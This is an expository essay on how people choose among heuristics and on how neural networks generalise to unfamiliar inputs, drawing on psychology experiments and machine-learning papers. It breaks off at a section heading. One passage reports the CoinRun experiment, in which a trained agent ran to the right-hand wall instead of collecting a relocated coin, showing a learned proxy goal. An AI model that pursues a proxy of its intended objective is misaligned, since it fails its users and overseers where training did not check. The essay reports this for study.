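# Context-dependent heuristics in people and AI models, and predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

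## Heuristics, training data and unfamiliar inputs

A heuristic is a simple rule for making a judgement or decision that uses part of the available information and works well on some kinds of problem. People know many heuristics and choose among them by context, and psychologists have studied how they do this for several decades. More recently, researchers have asked whether a single neural network, the kind of trained program behind current AI models, can also contain several heuristics, with context determining which one it uses. This matters for predicting a model's behaviour because developers mostly test it on inputs that resemble its training data, and people then use it on inputs that differ from that data.

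### Take-the-best

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people generally look for an option that is good enough, because finding the best one is often beyond anyone's ability. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used heuristics to explain errors of judgement, and the word took on slightly negative connotations. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) returned to Simon's view. They wrote one heuristic out as an exact procedure and tested it against standard statistical methods.

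The procedure, take-the-best, chooses between two options. Their example asks which German city has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne. Someone who does not know may still know things that tend to go with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. Take-the-best goes through these attributes one at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as one city has an attribute that the other lacks, the person chooses the city that has it and stops. If no attribute separates the cities, the person guesses. (In the 1996 version a step comes before all this: a person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one.) The reliability of an attribute, which psychologists call its validity, is a simple proportion:

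validity = correct answers the attribute gives ÷ pairs of options that differ on it

Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football attribute has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, but it distinguishes between the two cities in only 2 percent of pairs.

Psychologists call such attributes cues. They also use the word for any feature of the situation that influences which heuristic a person applies. A deadline can be a cue in this broader sense because it may change how a person decides which city is larger, even though it carries no information about the answer.

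Take-the-best ignores every attribute after the deciding one, so contrary evidence further down the list cannot reverse the choice. Tallying, another heuristic, counts the attributes in each city's favour and gives them equal weight. In one pair of cities that Gigerenzer and Goldstein work through, the two heuristics give opposite answers because the first city wins on the best attribute that separates the cities, but the second wins the count by three to two.

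Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Averaged over every level of knowledge, take-the-best was right in 65.8 percent of cases, about the same as tallying (65.6 percent) and multiple regression (65.7 percent), a statistical method that fits a separate weight to each attribute. But take-the-best looked up an average of only 5.9 out of a possible 20 pieces of information, while regression used all of them and had the true populations available when its weights were calculated.

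### Why the environment matters

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the result with a standard decomposition of the error that a method makes when it learns from a sample and then predicts new cases:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of what a method would learn from many different samples. Variance is how much the learned pattern changes from one sample to the next. A flexible method can have little bias and still predict badly, because it fits chance variation in the sample along with the true pattern. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London, more flexible curves always matched the sample better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the temperatures on other days. A rule like take-the-best has little to estimate, so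 it is less prone to this error when data are scarce.

Take-the-best, a rule that stops at the first attribute on which two options differ, can predict less accurately than a more complex rule even in an environment that seems to suit it. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that recalculates the reliability of each attribute to account for the attributes already consulted. They built two artificial environments. In one, every attribute was as closely related to the right answer as it could be, and the attributes differed only in how many pairs they separated. Plain take-the-best predicted better there. In the other, the attributes were unrelated to each other, and their importance fell so steeply that the lesser ones could never jointly outweigh a greater one. Take-the-best had no bias in this environment, but the more complex version predicted better because it had lower variance.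 The accuracy of a heuristic therefore depends on the structure of the environment and the number of observations the learner has had, as well as on the heuristic itself.

### How a neural network comes to follow rules

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. To train a network, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the desired output is the next word or fragment of a word. Any heuristics the network follows are by-products of reducing this error, not rules that a developer wrote.

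The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the developer trained the network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe training as a search for a function *f* that makes the following quantity small:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from the training distribution

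Here X is an input, Y is the desired output, ℓ is a penalty for missing it, and E is the average. The formula has no term for inputs outside the training distribution, so the network's behaviour on them is a side effect of how it learned to do well on the rest.

Most language models contain small components called attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head computes how relevant the earlier positions are and draws information from the relevant ones. One head might connect a pronoun with a name, for instance. A model has many heads working in parallel, so different heads could conceivably serve different heuristics.

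After the main training, a model's behaviour can still change in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. With in-context learning, the model adapts to examples in its prompt, and its weights stay the same. For example, a user who types three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word will probably get the French for it without asking for a translation. The effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

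Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network a behaviour depends on. They disable a part, for example by replacing an attention head's output with zeros, and look at what changes. If an ability disappears, it depended on that part, directly or indirectly. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence that the part normally plays no role, since another part may be able to replace its function.

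### Degrees of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar, or "out of distribution", input is one that the training distribution does not cover. Developers normally test a network on examples held back from the same source as the training data. These examples are new to the network but not unfamiliar, because they are the same kind of input it was trained on. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that when the source changes, features that predicted the right answer in training can become irrelevant or misleading.

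How far an input lies outside the training distribution, and in which direction, also matters. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that recognises forks. A new fork of much the same design, seen from a familiar angle, lies barely outside the distribution. If the network has seen only forks with three to five tines, a fork with six differs from the training examples in only one respect, but that respect is important. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, lies far outside the distribution.

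Many inputs fall between the familiar and the wholly new because they combine known features in new ways, and a model's success on familiar combinations can be a misleading guide to how it will handle them. In an example from *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), the training pictures show water birds on water, land birds on land and land birds on water, and the test adds water birds on land. Every land background in the training pictures comes with a land bird, so a network that relied on this pattern would make no mistakes as a result until it met the new group. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) reports this general type of failure in a network that learned to draw pairs of small figures from numbers describing them. The network reproduced the training pictures almost perfectly but failed when the test covered all possible pairings.

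Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measured how accuracy declines as test problems become less like the training data. They trained language models from scratch on letter puzzles that apply two operations in a row. One operation moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to write out the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The whole output was correct every time when the test used the same sequence of operations as the training data, 0.01 percent of the time when each operation was familiar but the sequence was new, and never when the operations themselves were new.

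Part of this steep drop comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a near miss. Edit distance, which measures how much of the output would need correcting, rose gradually, from 0 for familiar puzzles to 0.13 for new sequences, 0.17 for puzzles with one new operation and 0.30 for wholly new ones. On the new sequences, the models got the intermediate steps right but the answers wrong, apparently because they finished each puzzle like the most similar one from training. They adapted quickly when fine-tuning included a tiny share of the missing puzzles. The models were trained only on letter puzzles, so these figures don't show how often a leading model would fail on a new combination. A leading model's much broader training will also have covered far more of the combinations.

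Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples, B the largest possible penalty on one example, and Δ the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The guarantee weakens as the distance grows. Indeed it vanishes rather early: the average error can never exceed B, so the inequality is empty once Δ reaches one half, and for a test made up entirely of new combinations Δ is 1.

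Some inputs are new kinds of situation rather than new combinations, and even the right answer may be undetermined. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the worktop. The training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral, because nothing in them is relevant to vases.

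### Two rules, one perfect score

The vase is a case of underdetermination, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other inputs. This can happen even without a strange new object. Suppose a network learns to pick the larger of two cities from three attributes, listed from most to least reliable: a top-division football team, a fast rail link and a university. It is trained on the first four pairs below.

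| Pair | First city has | Second city has | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | team, rail, university | university | first | first |
| Training 2 | rail | team, rail | second | second |
| Training 3 | rail | nothing | first | first |
| Training 4 | university | team, rail | second | second |
| New | team | rail, university | first | second |

If the answers in the first four rows are all correct, a network gets full marks on them whether it follows take-the-best or tallying. Only a pair on which the rules disagree, such as the fifth, can show which one it learned. A longer test would not help if its pairs came from the same source as the training data and so never set the team against the other two attributes together.

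D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Their example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and the same early curve. With the first pair, however, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5 percent. The pair a fitting procedure returns depends on its starting values. The same problem occurs in larger systems, where networks with equal test scores can follow different rules. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the point for models that predict how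 an environment responds to actions: their accuracy in training does not determine what they will predict for new combinations of states and actions.

Underdetermination is different from training data favouring the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate rule for those pictures had to use it. In the city example, the data favour neither rule, so a developer could get the desired one without losing accuracy if there were a way to specify it.

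Sometimes people discover a second rule only by changing the test. Plaut describes a 2022 experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a trained program has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program collected it about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before. The rules "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward throughout training.

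A network that produces such results may have learned both take-the-best and tallying, and may use one or the other depending on something else in the input, such as the wording of the question. It would still answer all four training pairs correctly. Whether a model does hold several heuristics and switch between them by context has to be tested by experiment. Research on people provides concepts for this work and shows how hard such claims are to establish. Knowing that the network contains both rules would not be enough to predict its answer for the fifth pair of cities, because the two rules give different answers. A forecaster would also need to know which features of the input trigger each rule, and whether they still do so when the input is unfamiliar.

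## How people choose among heuristics

A person who knows both take-the-best and tallying still has to use one of them on any given pair of cities. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how this happens. Each describes a selector, meaning whatever maps cues in the situation to the heuristic that governs the response, but the accounts differ on what the selector learns and which cues influence it. Most also cover fuller calculation, in which a person weighs all the available information, so in these accounts people choose among "strategies", which include both heuristics and calculation.

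### Weighing effort against accuracy

In 1978 the psychologists Beach and Mitchell proposed that people choose a strategy by comparing costs and benefits. Each strategy has some chance of leading to a correct answer, which brings a benefit, and each takes effort to carry out. A person estimates both and picks the strategy for which the following is largest:

net benefit = expected benefit − cost of using the strategy

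More accurate strategies generally take more effort, so the best choice depends on how much accuracy matters. For example, someone might compare mortgages line by line but choose lunch by its price.

Beach and Mitchell gave no way to measure effort. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured it by counting the elementary steps in each strategy, such as reading a number or comparing two values. The count can depend heavily on what a person already knows. Suppose two options differ on all five of their attributes. Weighted adding sums the reliabilities of the attributes that favour each option and picks the option with the higher total. This takes 16 steps under the counting rules that Lieder and Griffiths (2017) later used in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*. Take-the-best takes only 2 steps if the person knows which attribute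 is the most reliable, but it can take 13 if they have to find that attribute by reading down a list of reliabilities.

Payne and colleagues simulated ten strategies for choosing between gambles and found that no single heuristic did well under all conditions. An earlier simulation by Johnson and Payne suggests why. When the outcomes of a gamble were about equally likely, a heuristic that ignored the probabilities and added up the payoffs was quite accurate. When some outcomes were much likelier than others, its accuracy dropped sharply, and the best heuristic was to look only at the most likely outcome. Under tight deadlines, several heuristics were clearly more accurate than weighted adding, probably because they were closer to finished when time ran out.

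To find out whether people adapt in the same way, Payne and colleagues asked participants to choose between gambles. Each gamble paid between $0 and $9.99 depending on the outcome, and all the gambles in a set had the same outcome probabilities. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the problems and no limit in the other half. The problems also varied independently in whether the outcomes were about equally likely or had very unequal probabilities. Each participant saw ten problems of each of the four kinds in random order. Participants had to click on a cell to see the number in it, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long. Someone who weighs every payoff spends about 25 percent of the time on payoffs for the most likely outcome, while someone who uses a heuristic like take-the-best can spend up to 100 percent of the time on them.

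Participants concentrated more on the most likely outcome when the probabilities were very unequal and when they had a time limit. They adjusted from one problem to the next without being told how well their choices had turned out. The time limit could have produced part of its effect without any change in strategy, since a person who starts with the most likely outcome and runs out of time will also have looked mostly at that outcome. The effect of unequal probabilities is harder to explain this way.

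These results fit the cost-benefit account, but the account doesn't specify how people weigh costs against benefits. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that money, accuracy, effort and time would all have to be put on a single scale, and that the theory doesn't specify how. The account also risks an infinite regress, because a person would need a strategy for comparing strategies and would have to choose that one too. Lieder and Griffiths add that a complete comparison would usually take much longer than using the most accurate strategy.

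### Learning what works on average

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoided the regress by replacing deliberation with learning. Their theory is called strategy selection learning, or SSL. It assumes that a person has an expectancy *q* for each strategy, a number that grows as the strategy earns rewards. The probability of choosing strategy *i* on trial *t* is that strategy's share of the total:

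p_t(i) = q_t(i) / Σ_j q_t(j)

After each decision, the payoff *r* changes the expectancy of the strategy that the person used:

q_t(i) = q_{t−1}(i) + I_{t−1}(i) · r_{t−1}(i)

Here I is 1 for the strategy used and 0 for the others, and *r* is negative if the person lost money. The starting values are

q_1(i) = r_correct · w · β_i

where r_correct is the payoff for a correct decision, β_i is the person's initial preference for strategy *i* (the preferences add up to 1), and *w* represents how firmly the person holds these preferences. The larger *w* is, the more experience it takes to change them. The theory also allows for slips, in which a person picks a strategy but doesn't follow it correctly.

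Rieskamp used these equations to reanalyse an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 participants judged which of two companies' shares would do better. A correct answer earned 7 pence, and each of six pieces of information about the companies cost 1 penny. Buying all six left a profit of at most 1 penny, while guessing without buying anything earned 3.5 pence on average. If people had weighed costs and benefits from the start, they should have chosen a strategy that needed little information. But Rieskamp estimated that the average participant began with a preference of 0.59 for weighted adding and 0.41 for take-the-best, and attributed the behaviour at the end of the experiment to learning. By then, 11 participants were probably using take-the-best. Participants differed widely, and 10 of the 24 seem to have preferred take-the-best from the beginning.

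The average estimate of *w* was 18, which gives a total starting expectancy of 7 × 18 = 126, divided into about 74 for weighted adding and 52 for take-the-best. If we ignore the cost of information, each success with take-the-best adds 7 to its expectancy. Four successes in a row raise its expectancy to 80 and the probability of choosing it from 41 to 52 percent. Later successes add the same 7 to a larger total, so each one changes the probability less.

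With these settings, SSL gave the participants' actual choices an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Rieskamp doesn't think this refutes the cost-benefit account, because a rough weighing of costs and benefits could determine the initial preferences. He also stresses that researchers can't observe a strategy directly. They infer it from what people look up and choose, and a model without separate strategies might fit the same behaviour.

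Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory in two environments. Participants made 168 choices, each between two investment options, in seven blocks of 24, and learned after each choice whether they had been right. Five yes-or-no attributes described each option, and participants could see how reliable each attribute was. In one environment take-the-best was the better strategy, because the less reliable attributes together could not outweigh the most reliable one. In the other environment they could, so weighted adding was better.

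The better strategy led to a reward 92 percent of the time and the worse one 58 percent. Lieder and Griffiths simulated this experiment with a gain of 15 cents for a correct choice and a loss of 15 cents for a wrong one. The better strategy's expectancy then rises by an average of 12.6 cents with each use and the worse one's by 2.4 cents, so people gradually come to favour the better strategy.

Rieskamp and Otto found that when the two strategies disagreed, participants followed take-the-best more and more often in the environment that suited it, and less and less often in the other. SSL describes this gradual change well. When Lieder and Griffiths fitted SSL and their own model to the results, SSL's squared error was less than half that of their model (0.0018 against 0.0043).

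People seem to start with weighted adding and learn when they can ignore information. *The environment matters*, which compares individuals with pairs working together, also reports this tendency. Individuals and pairs both adapted to their environment over time, but they did better from the start where weighted adding was the best strategy. Pairs learned faster than individuals where take-the-best was better.

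SSL keeps one expectancy per strategy for a whole environment, so it learns what works best on average there. It therefore can't explain the experiment by Payne and colleagues. Their participants received no feedback, so their expectancies would have stayed the same, and SSL would predict that the probability of using a given strategy was the same on every problem, with or without a deadline.

### Children's arithmetic

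Children who are learning to add also choose among strategies. To work out 3 + 4, a child might count three fingers, then four more, and then count them all. It is quicker to count to three and continue for four more, and quicker still to start from four, the larger number, and count up three. Eventually the child may remember the answer. Svenson and Sjöberg found in 1983 that these strategies overlap during the first three years of school. Counting everything out became more common and then declined, while remembering the answer became steadily more common until it was the main strategy.

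Shrager and Siegler (1998), in *SCADS*, describe a computer model of this process. Whenever the model uses a strategy, it strengthens an association between that strategy and the type of problem, and it does so most when the answer is correct. It also learns an association between each strategy and problems in general. Faced with a new problem, it chooses the strategy for which this product is largest:

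association with this type of problem × association with problems in general

SCADS allows the choice of strategy to vary from one problem to the next. It matches children's behaviour in at least eight ways, including which strategies it discovers and in what order. It can discover a new strategy without first failing with an old one. SSL assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot discover new ones.

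Children are slow to use a new strategy widely, but problems on which it has a large advantage can speed this up. Siegler and Jenkins found that children who had recently discovered counting up from the larger number began to use it much more widely after they met problems such as 4 + 25. Counting everything out is only a little slower on a small sum but very laborious on 4 + 25, so such problems give the child strong evidence about which strategy is better. The SCADS model also generalises new strategies more widely after such problems.

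The model has three limitations. It needs each problem's type or types specified in advance. It learns only from whether an answer was right, so speed doesn't affect what it learns. And because it multiplies the two associations, a strong general habit can override what it has learned about a particular type of problem. Suppose that counting up from the larger number has an association of 8 with problems like 4 + 25 and 5 with problems in general, while counting everything out has associations of 3 and 20. The products are 40 and 60, so the model counts everything out, even though counting up has a better record on this type of problem. Lieder and Griffiths found an effect of this kind when they applied SCADS to the gambles of Payne and colleagues. The model settled on one strategy for every problem, with or without a deadline.

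### Strategies that the situation rules out

People may have fewer strategies to choose from than the models suggest. In 2011 Marewski and Schooler proposed that each strategy has a "cognitive niche", a set of situations in which a person can apply it at all. Many strategies need information that is missing from a situation or that the person can't remember, so the person can't use them and doesn't have to compare how much effort they take or how well they have worked before.

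In the city problem, someone who has heard of only one of the two cities can choose the one they recognise, but can't compare the cities' attributes. Someone who has heard of both can't decide by recognition, but can use take-the-best or tallying if they know some facts about the cities. Someone who has heard of neither can only guess. What a person knows therefore determines much of which strategy they use, even if they haven't learned which works best.

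This makes choosing a strategy easier and may explain why people can often do it quickly. It doesn't fully explain how they choose, because several strategies may still be applicable. Participants in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, for example, had all the information they needed for both take-the-best and weighted adding, so something else had to determine which one they used.

### The value of computation

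Lieder and Griffiths returned to the idea of costs and benefits, but in their model people learn to predict them. They based it on rational metareasoning, a theory from artificial intelligence about how a system with limited time should decide what to compute. The central quantity is the value of computation (VOC) of using strategy *s* on a particular problem:

VOC(s, problem) = E[U | s, problem] − γ · E[T | s, problem]

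U is the utility of the result, T is the time the strategy takes, and E is the expected value. γ is the value of each unit of time, which depends on what else the person could gain in that time. It puts time and reward on a single scale, which the older account did not do.

The following invented example compares a fast strategy with a slower, more accurate one. A correct answer is worth 10 points.

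| | Fast strategy | Slow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 70% | 90% |
| Expected utility | 7 points | 9 points |
| Time | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| VOC if γ = 0.1 points per second | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| VOC if γ = 0.5 points per second | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The slow strategy is better when time has little value, but the fast strategy becomes better as the value of time rises, even though the accuracy of each stays the same. The switch happens at γ = 0.25, where the slow strategy's 2 extra points are worth exactly as much as the 8 extra seconds it takes. A strict deadline can have a similar effect. If it interrupts the slow strategy after 5 seconds, the person has to answer from a half-finished calculation, which lowers the strategy's expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths treated the 15-second limit this way when they simulated the experiment by Payne and colleagues.

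A person can't know the VOC of a strategy before using it, so the model predicts it from features of the problem that are easy to see, such as the number of options or the highest probability:

VOC(s, problem) ≈ Σ_k w^R_{k,s} · f_k − γ · Σ_k w^T_{k,s} · f_k

Each f_k is a feature. The weights w^R represent how that feature affects the reward from strategy *s*, and the weights w^T represent how it affects the time. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the model converts the first sum into a probability. After each problem, the learner updates the weights of the strategy it used. It also estimates γ from the rate at which it has earned rewards.

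Learning from features lets the model choose a strategy for a problem it has never seen, as long as the features are informative. It also avoids the regress of reasoning about how to reason, because the learner only computes a few weighted sums. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a simple neural network could do this in a single pass, and that the brain could choose a strategy in a fraction of a second.

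The model sometimes tries strategies that don't look best, including ones it has rarely used, so that it keeps learning about them. For each strategy, it randomly draws a plausible set of weights, according to how uncertain it still is about them, and then chooses the strategy with the highest VOC under those weights. This randomness could be one reason why people vary in how they solve the same problem. When Lieder and Griffiths simulated children's addition without it, the model never took up the quicker ways of counting.

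With it, their model reproduced the main changes in children's strategies about as well as SCADS. But Lieder and Griffiths had to make the two quicker counting strategies available at the right point in the simulation, because the model can't discover them. Their model did better than SCADS on the gambles. It predicted that both time pressure and unequal probabilities would make people use fast heuristics more, whereas SCADS predicted almost no change.

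### Choosing how to sort a list

Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods for sorting numbers, so that they could test their model on strategies they could observe directly. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, but its time can grow with the square of the list's length. Merge sort combines small sorted groups into larger ones. It has more overhead but is much faster on long lists that are far from sorted.

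Participants practised sorting eleven lists of 4 to 32 numbers, using an assigned method each time. They then chose a method for each of a series of new lists. They knew they would have to sort one of these lists with the method they had chosen, which gave them a reason to prefer the quicker method.

| Type of list | Quicker method | Participants' choice of merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly in reverse order | merge sort | 82% |
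| Long, nearly in order | cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly in order | cocktail sort | 27% |

83 percent of participants chose merge sort more often for the lists that suited it than for the others. The metareasoning model did so in 70.5 percent of simulations. SSL failed because it went by averages, and cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so SSL would prefer it for the long reversed lists too. The standard versions of SCADS also failed. One version reached 59 percent, but only after Lieder and Griffiths gave it categories designed for this experiment and included time in its rewards.

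The long test lists had 49 to 64 numbers, more than any list in the practice session, so participants must have extended what they had learned about length and order. They may have done this differently from the model. They had carried out both methods step by step, and some of them may have understood why cocktail sort would be slow on a long reversed list. The model learns only from times and results, which could be why people did better.

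### Learning how much to think

If people learn the value of their time, they should think less when thinking isn't worth the time. Another experiment by Lieder and Griffiths, also with 100 participants, offered four kinds of gambles and let people skip any they didn't want. In one kind, every outcome was worth about 1,000 points, so it was best to pick at random and move on. The other three kinds were not worth the time. The experiment had three four-minute blocks, and participants could see as many gambles as they had time for.

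Participants looked at the payoffs in 37 percent of problems in the first block, but in only 19 percent in the last. As a result, they earned more points per second, and their average reward per decision did not change significantly. They also learned to choose at random mainly when all the outcomes were good.

Participants could have looked less simply because they were bored, so Lieder and Griffiths designed a further experiment in which people should learn to think more. It began with a mixture of high-stakes and low-stakes gambles, so time spent on the low-stakes ones was largely wasted. Then the high-stakes gambles disappeared, and the low-stakes ones became the only way to win points. The 144 participants who passed an attention check examined 49 percent of the low-stakes gambles in the first block after the change and 59 percent in the last. Over the same period, the average number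 of items they looked at per gamble rose from 5.0 to 6.4. On gambles where every outcome was a loss, they looked at slightly less than before. Boredom would not produce this combination. The changes were smaller than the model had predicted, though, and people still ignored many gambles that were worth their time.

### Two kinds of problem in one environment

In each of Rieskamp and Otto's environments, one strategy was best throughout, so the results can't show whether people learned what works on average or what works on each kind of problem. Lieder and Griffiths argued in *When to use which heuristic* (2015) that SSL can explain how people adapt to uniform environments like these but not how they adapt to mixed ones. In 2017 they tested this with a task in which half of the problems suited take-the-best and half suited weighted adding.

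One hundred participants played a banker deciding which of two companies should get a loan. Each made 100 decisions based on three to six attributes of the companies, and the screen showed how reliable each attribute was. Some attributes, such as financial flexibility, were 83 to 95 percent reliable, while others, such as location, were 51 to 63 percent reliable. In the problems that suited take-the-best, exactly one attribute came from the more reliable group. In the problems that suited weighted adding, all the attributes came from the same group. The mix of reliabilities on the screen was therefore a cue to the better strategy.

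Take-the-best and weighted adding gave opposite answers on every problem. The suitable strategy's answer was rewarded 95 percent of the time, and the other answer 5 percent of the time. Using either strategy every time would therefore earn a reward about half the time. SSL can't do better than chance here, because it chooses between strategies by their expectancies, and both strategies earn the same reward on average. The metareasoning model can learn to connect the cue with the strategies, and in simulations it chose correctly more than 60 percent of the time.

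People's answers agreed with the suitable strategy in 76.2 percent of cases, rising from 70.4 percent in the first ten decisions to 80.4 percent in the last ten. All of the improvement came from problems that suited take-the-best, as one would expect if people start out preferring weighted adding and learn the exceptions.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that people only learn which of these two strategies is better on average, but weaker evidence that they learned to switch between them. People's first decisions, made before any feedback, already agreed with the suitable strategy 73 percent of the time, so they must have gained much of their skill from earlier experience. Lieder and Griffiths also acknowledge that participants might have used a single strategy that works on both kinds of problem. This objection applies less to the sorting experiment, because its participants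 named the method they wanted to use.

### Where the cues come from

SSL, SCADS and rational metareasoning all treat selection as learned from feedback, and in each the outcome also depends on the cues the learner attends to. SSL would succeed in the banker task if it kept separate expectancies for the two kinds of problem, but the person would already have to know that there were two kinds and how to tell them apart. SCADS has to be given the problem types in advance, and Lieder and Griffiths chose their model's features by hand. They suggest that a multilayer neural network could learn useful features from its errors, but their model doesn't do this.

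Which cues people notice can matter more than how much feedback they get. Suppose someone in the sorting experiment had noticed only how long the lists were. That person would have no basis for choosing different methods for a list of 60 numbers in nearly perfect order and one of the same length in nearly reverse order. More practice would not help unless it drew attention to the order of the numbers. Two people who knew the same strategies and practised on the same problems with the same feedback could therefore make different choices on a new list, because they had connected their past results with different features.

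## What people carry into a new situation

In most of the experiments described so far, people could learn which heuristic suited a task while doing it. Psychologists have also let people learn in one environment and then given them a different kind of problem, which is the human equivalent of an unfamiliar input. People bring heuristics that used to work, and they may see little sign that the new problem is different.

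### Jointmax and maximin

Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, asked whether they could predict people's errors on a new problem from the problems those people had faced before. They used one-shot games, which two players play only once. Each player chooses an action without knowing what the other will do, and the two choices together determine what each player earns.

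Their main example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| You choose B | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

B earns you more whatever the other player does (9 instead of 7, or 4 instead of 0). But if both players choose B, they get 4 each, when they could have had 7 each.

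A careful player could work out what the other player will probably do and then choose the best reply. Two heuristics avoid this effort. Jointmax looks for the outcome that is best for both players. It scores each outcome by the lower of the two payoffs:

score = min(your payoff, other player's payoff)

The scores here are 7, 0, 0 and 4, so a jointmax player chooses A. A maximin player ignores the other player's payoffs and picks the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. The worst result is 0 for A and 4 for B, so this player chooses B. That is the right choice for someone who only wants points, because B is better in both columns, but the player may never notice this.

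Each heuristic suits a different environment. If the players' interests usually coincide, an outcome that is good for you is probably good for the other player too, so they are likely to aim for it. If their interests usually conflict, the other player does well when you do badly, so it makes sense to choose an option whose worst outcome is still decent.

Callaway and colleagues propose that people come to use the heuristic *h* for which this average is highest:

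E[payoff from *h* − mental cost of *h*]

The average covers all the games and opponents a person tends to meet. It is similar to the value of computation in rational metareasoning, but it applies to a whole environment. The best heuristic can therefore still give a bad answer in a particular game. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone should tend to choose A if they are used to common interests and B if they are used to conflict.

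### The same four games after different histories

To test this, Callaway and colleagues recruited 600 people and divided them into 20 groups of 30. Everyone played 50 games against members of their own group and saw the result after each one. In each game, each player chose from three actions, and payoffs ranged from 0 to 9. Half the groups played common-interest games, in which the two players' payoffs were strongly correlated. The other half played competing-interest games, in which a high payoff for one player usually meant a low payoff for the other.

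Four of the 50 games were the same for everyone. They came in rounds 31, 38, 42 and 49, after participants had had time to adapt, with enough other games in between that people were unlikely to notice anything unusual. Each set an outcome that was good for both players against safer actions. These are a player's own payoffs in the first one:

| Your action | Other player chooses 1 | Other player chooses 2 | Other player chooses 3 |
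|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both players face the same payoffs. If both choose action 1, each gets 8, the highest joint payoff, so the jointmax heuristic selects action 1. Maximin selects the action with the best worst-case payoff, which is action 3 because it guarantees 5. After playing common-interest games, 193 of 300 participants chose action 1. After competing-interest games, only 75 of 300 did, and 143 chose action 3.

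The other shared games gave similar results. "Efficient action" in the table below means the action that can lead to the best outcome for both players.

| Shared game | Efficient action after common interests | Efficient action after competing interests | Average payoff after common interests | Average payoff after competing interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 25% | 5.09 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 53% | 34% | 5.52 | 4.04 |
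| 3 | 62% | 32% | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 58% | 21% | 5.19 | 3.42 |

Before the experiment, Callaway and colleagues registered predictions that the two sets of groups would choose differently in the shared games and that people used to common interests would earn more in them. Both predictions were correct.

In game 1, the efficient action is a good choice if enough other people also choose it. Enough people did in the common-interest groups, where it earned an average of 5.5 points against the actual mix of choices, compared with 5 for the safe action. In the competing-interest groups, it would have earned about 2.5. Participants with accurate expectations about their own group could therefore have behaved in much the same way without using either heuristic.

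Games 2 and 4 are better evidence that people used heuristics. In both, another action earned at least as many points as the efficient one whatever the other player did, so someone who only wanted points had no reason to prefer the efficient action, whatever they believed about the opponent. More than half of the participants still chose the efficient action after playing common-interest games. Game 2 was a prisoner's dilemma with a poor third action added, and it showed the smallest difference between the two sets of groups. This may be because its two main actions had the same minimum payoff, 1 point, so maximin gave no reason to prefer either.

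Preferences, like beliefs, are an alternative explanation. People who have played many games with common interests may come to care about the other players' payoffs, which would give them a good reason to choose the efficient action.

### Predicting the later games

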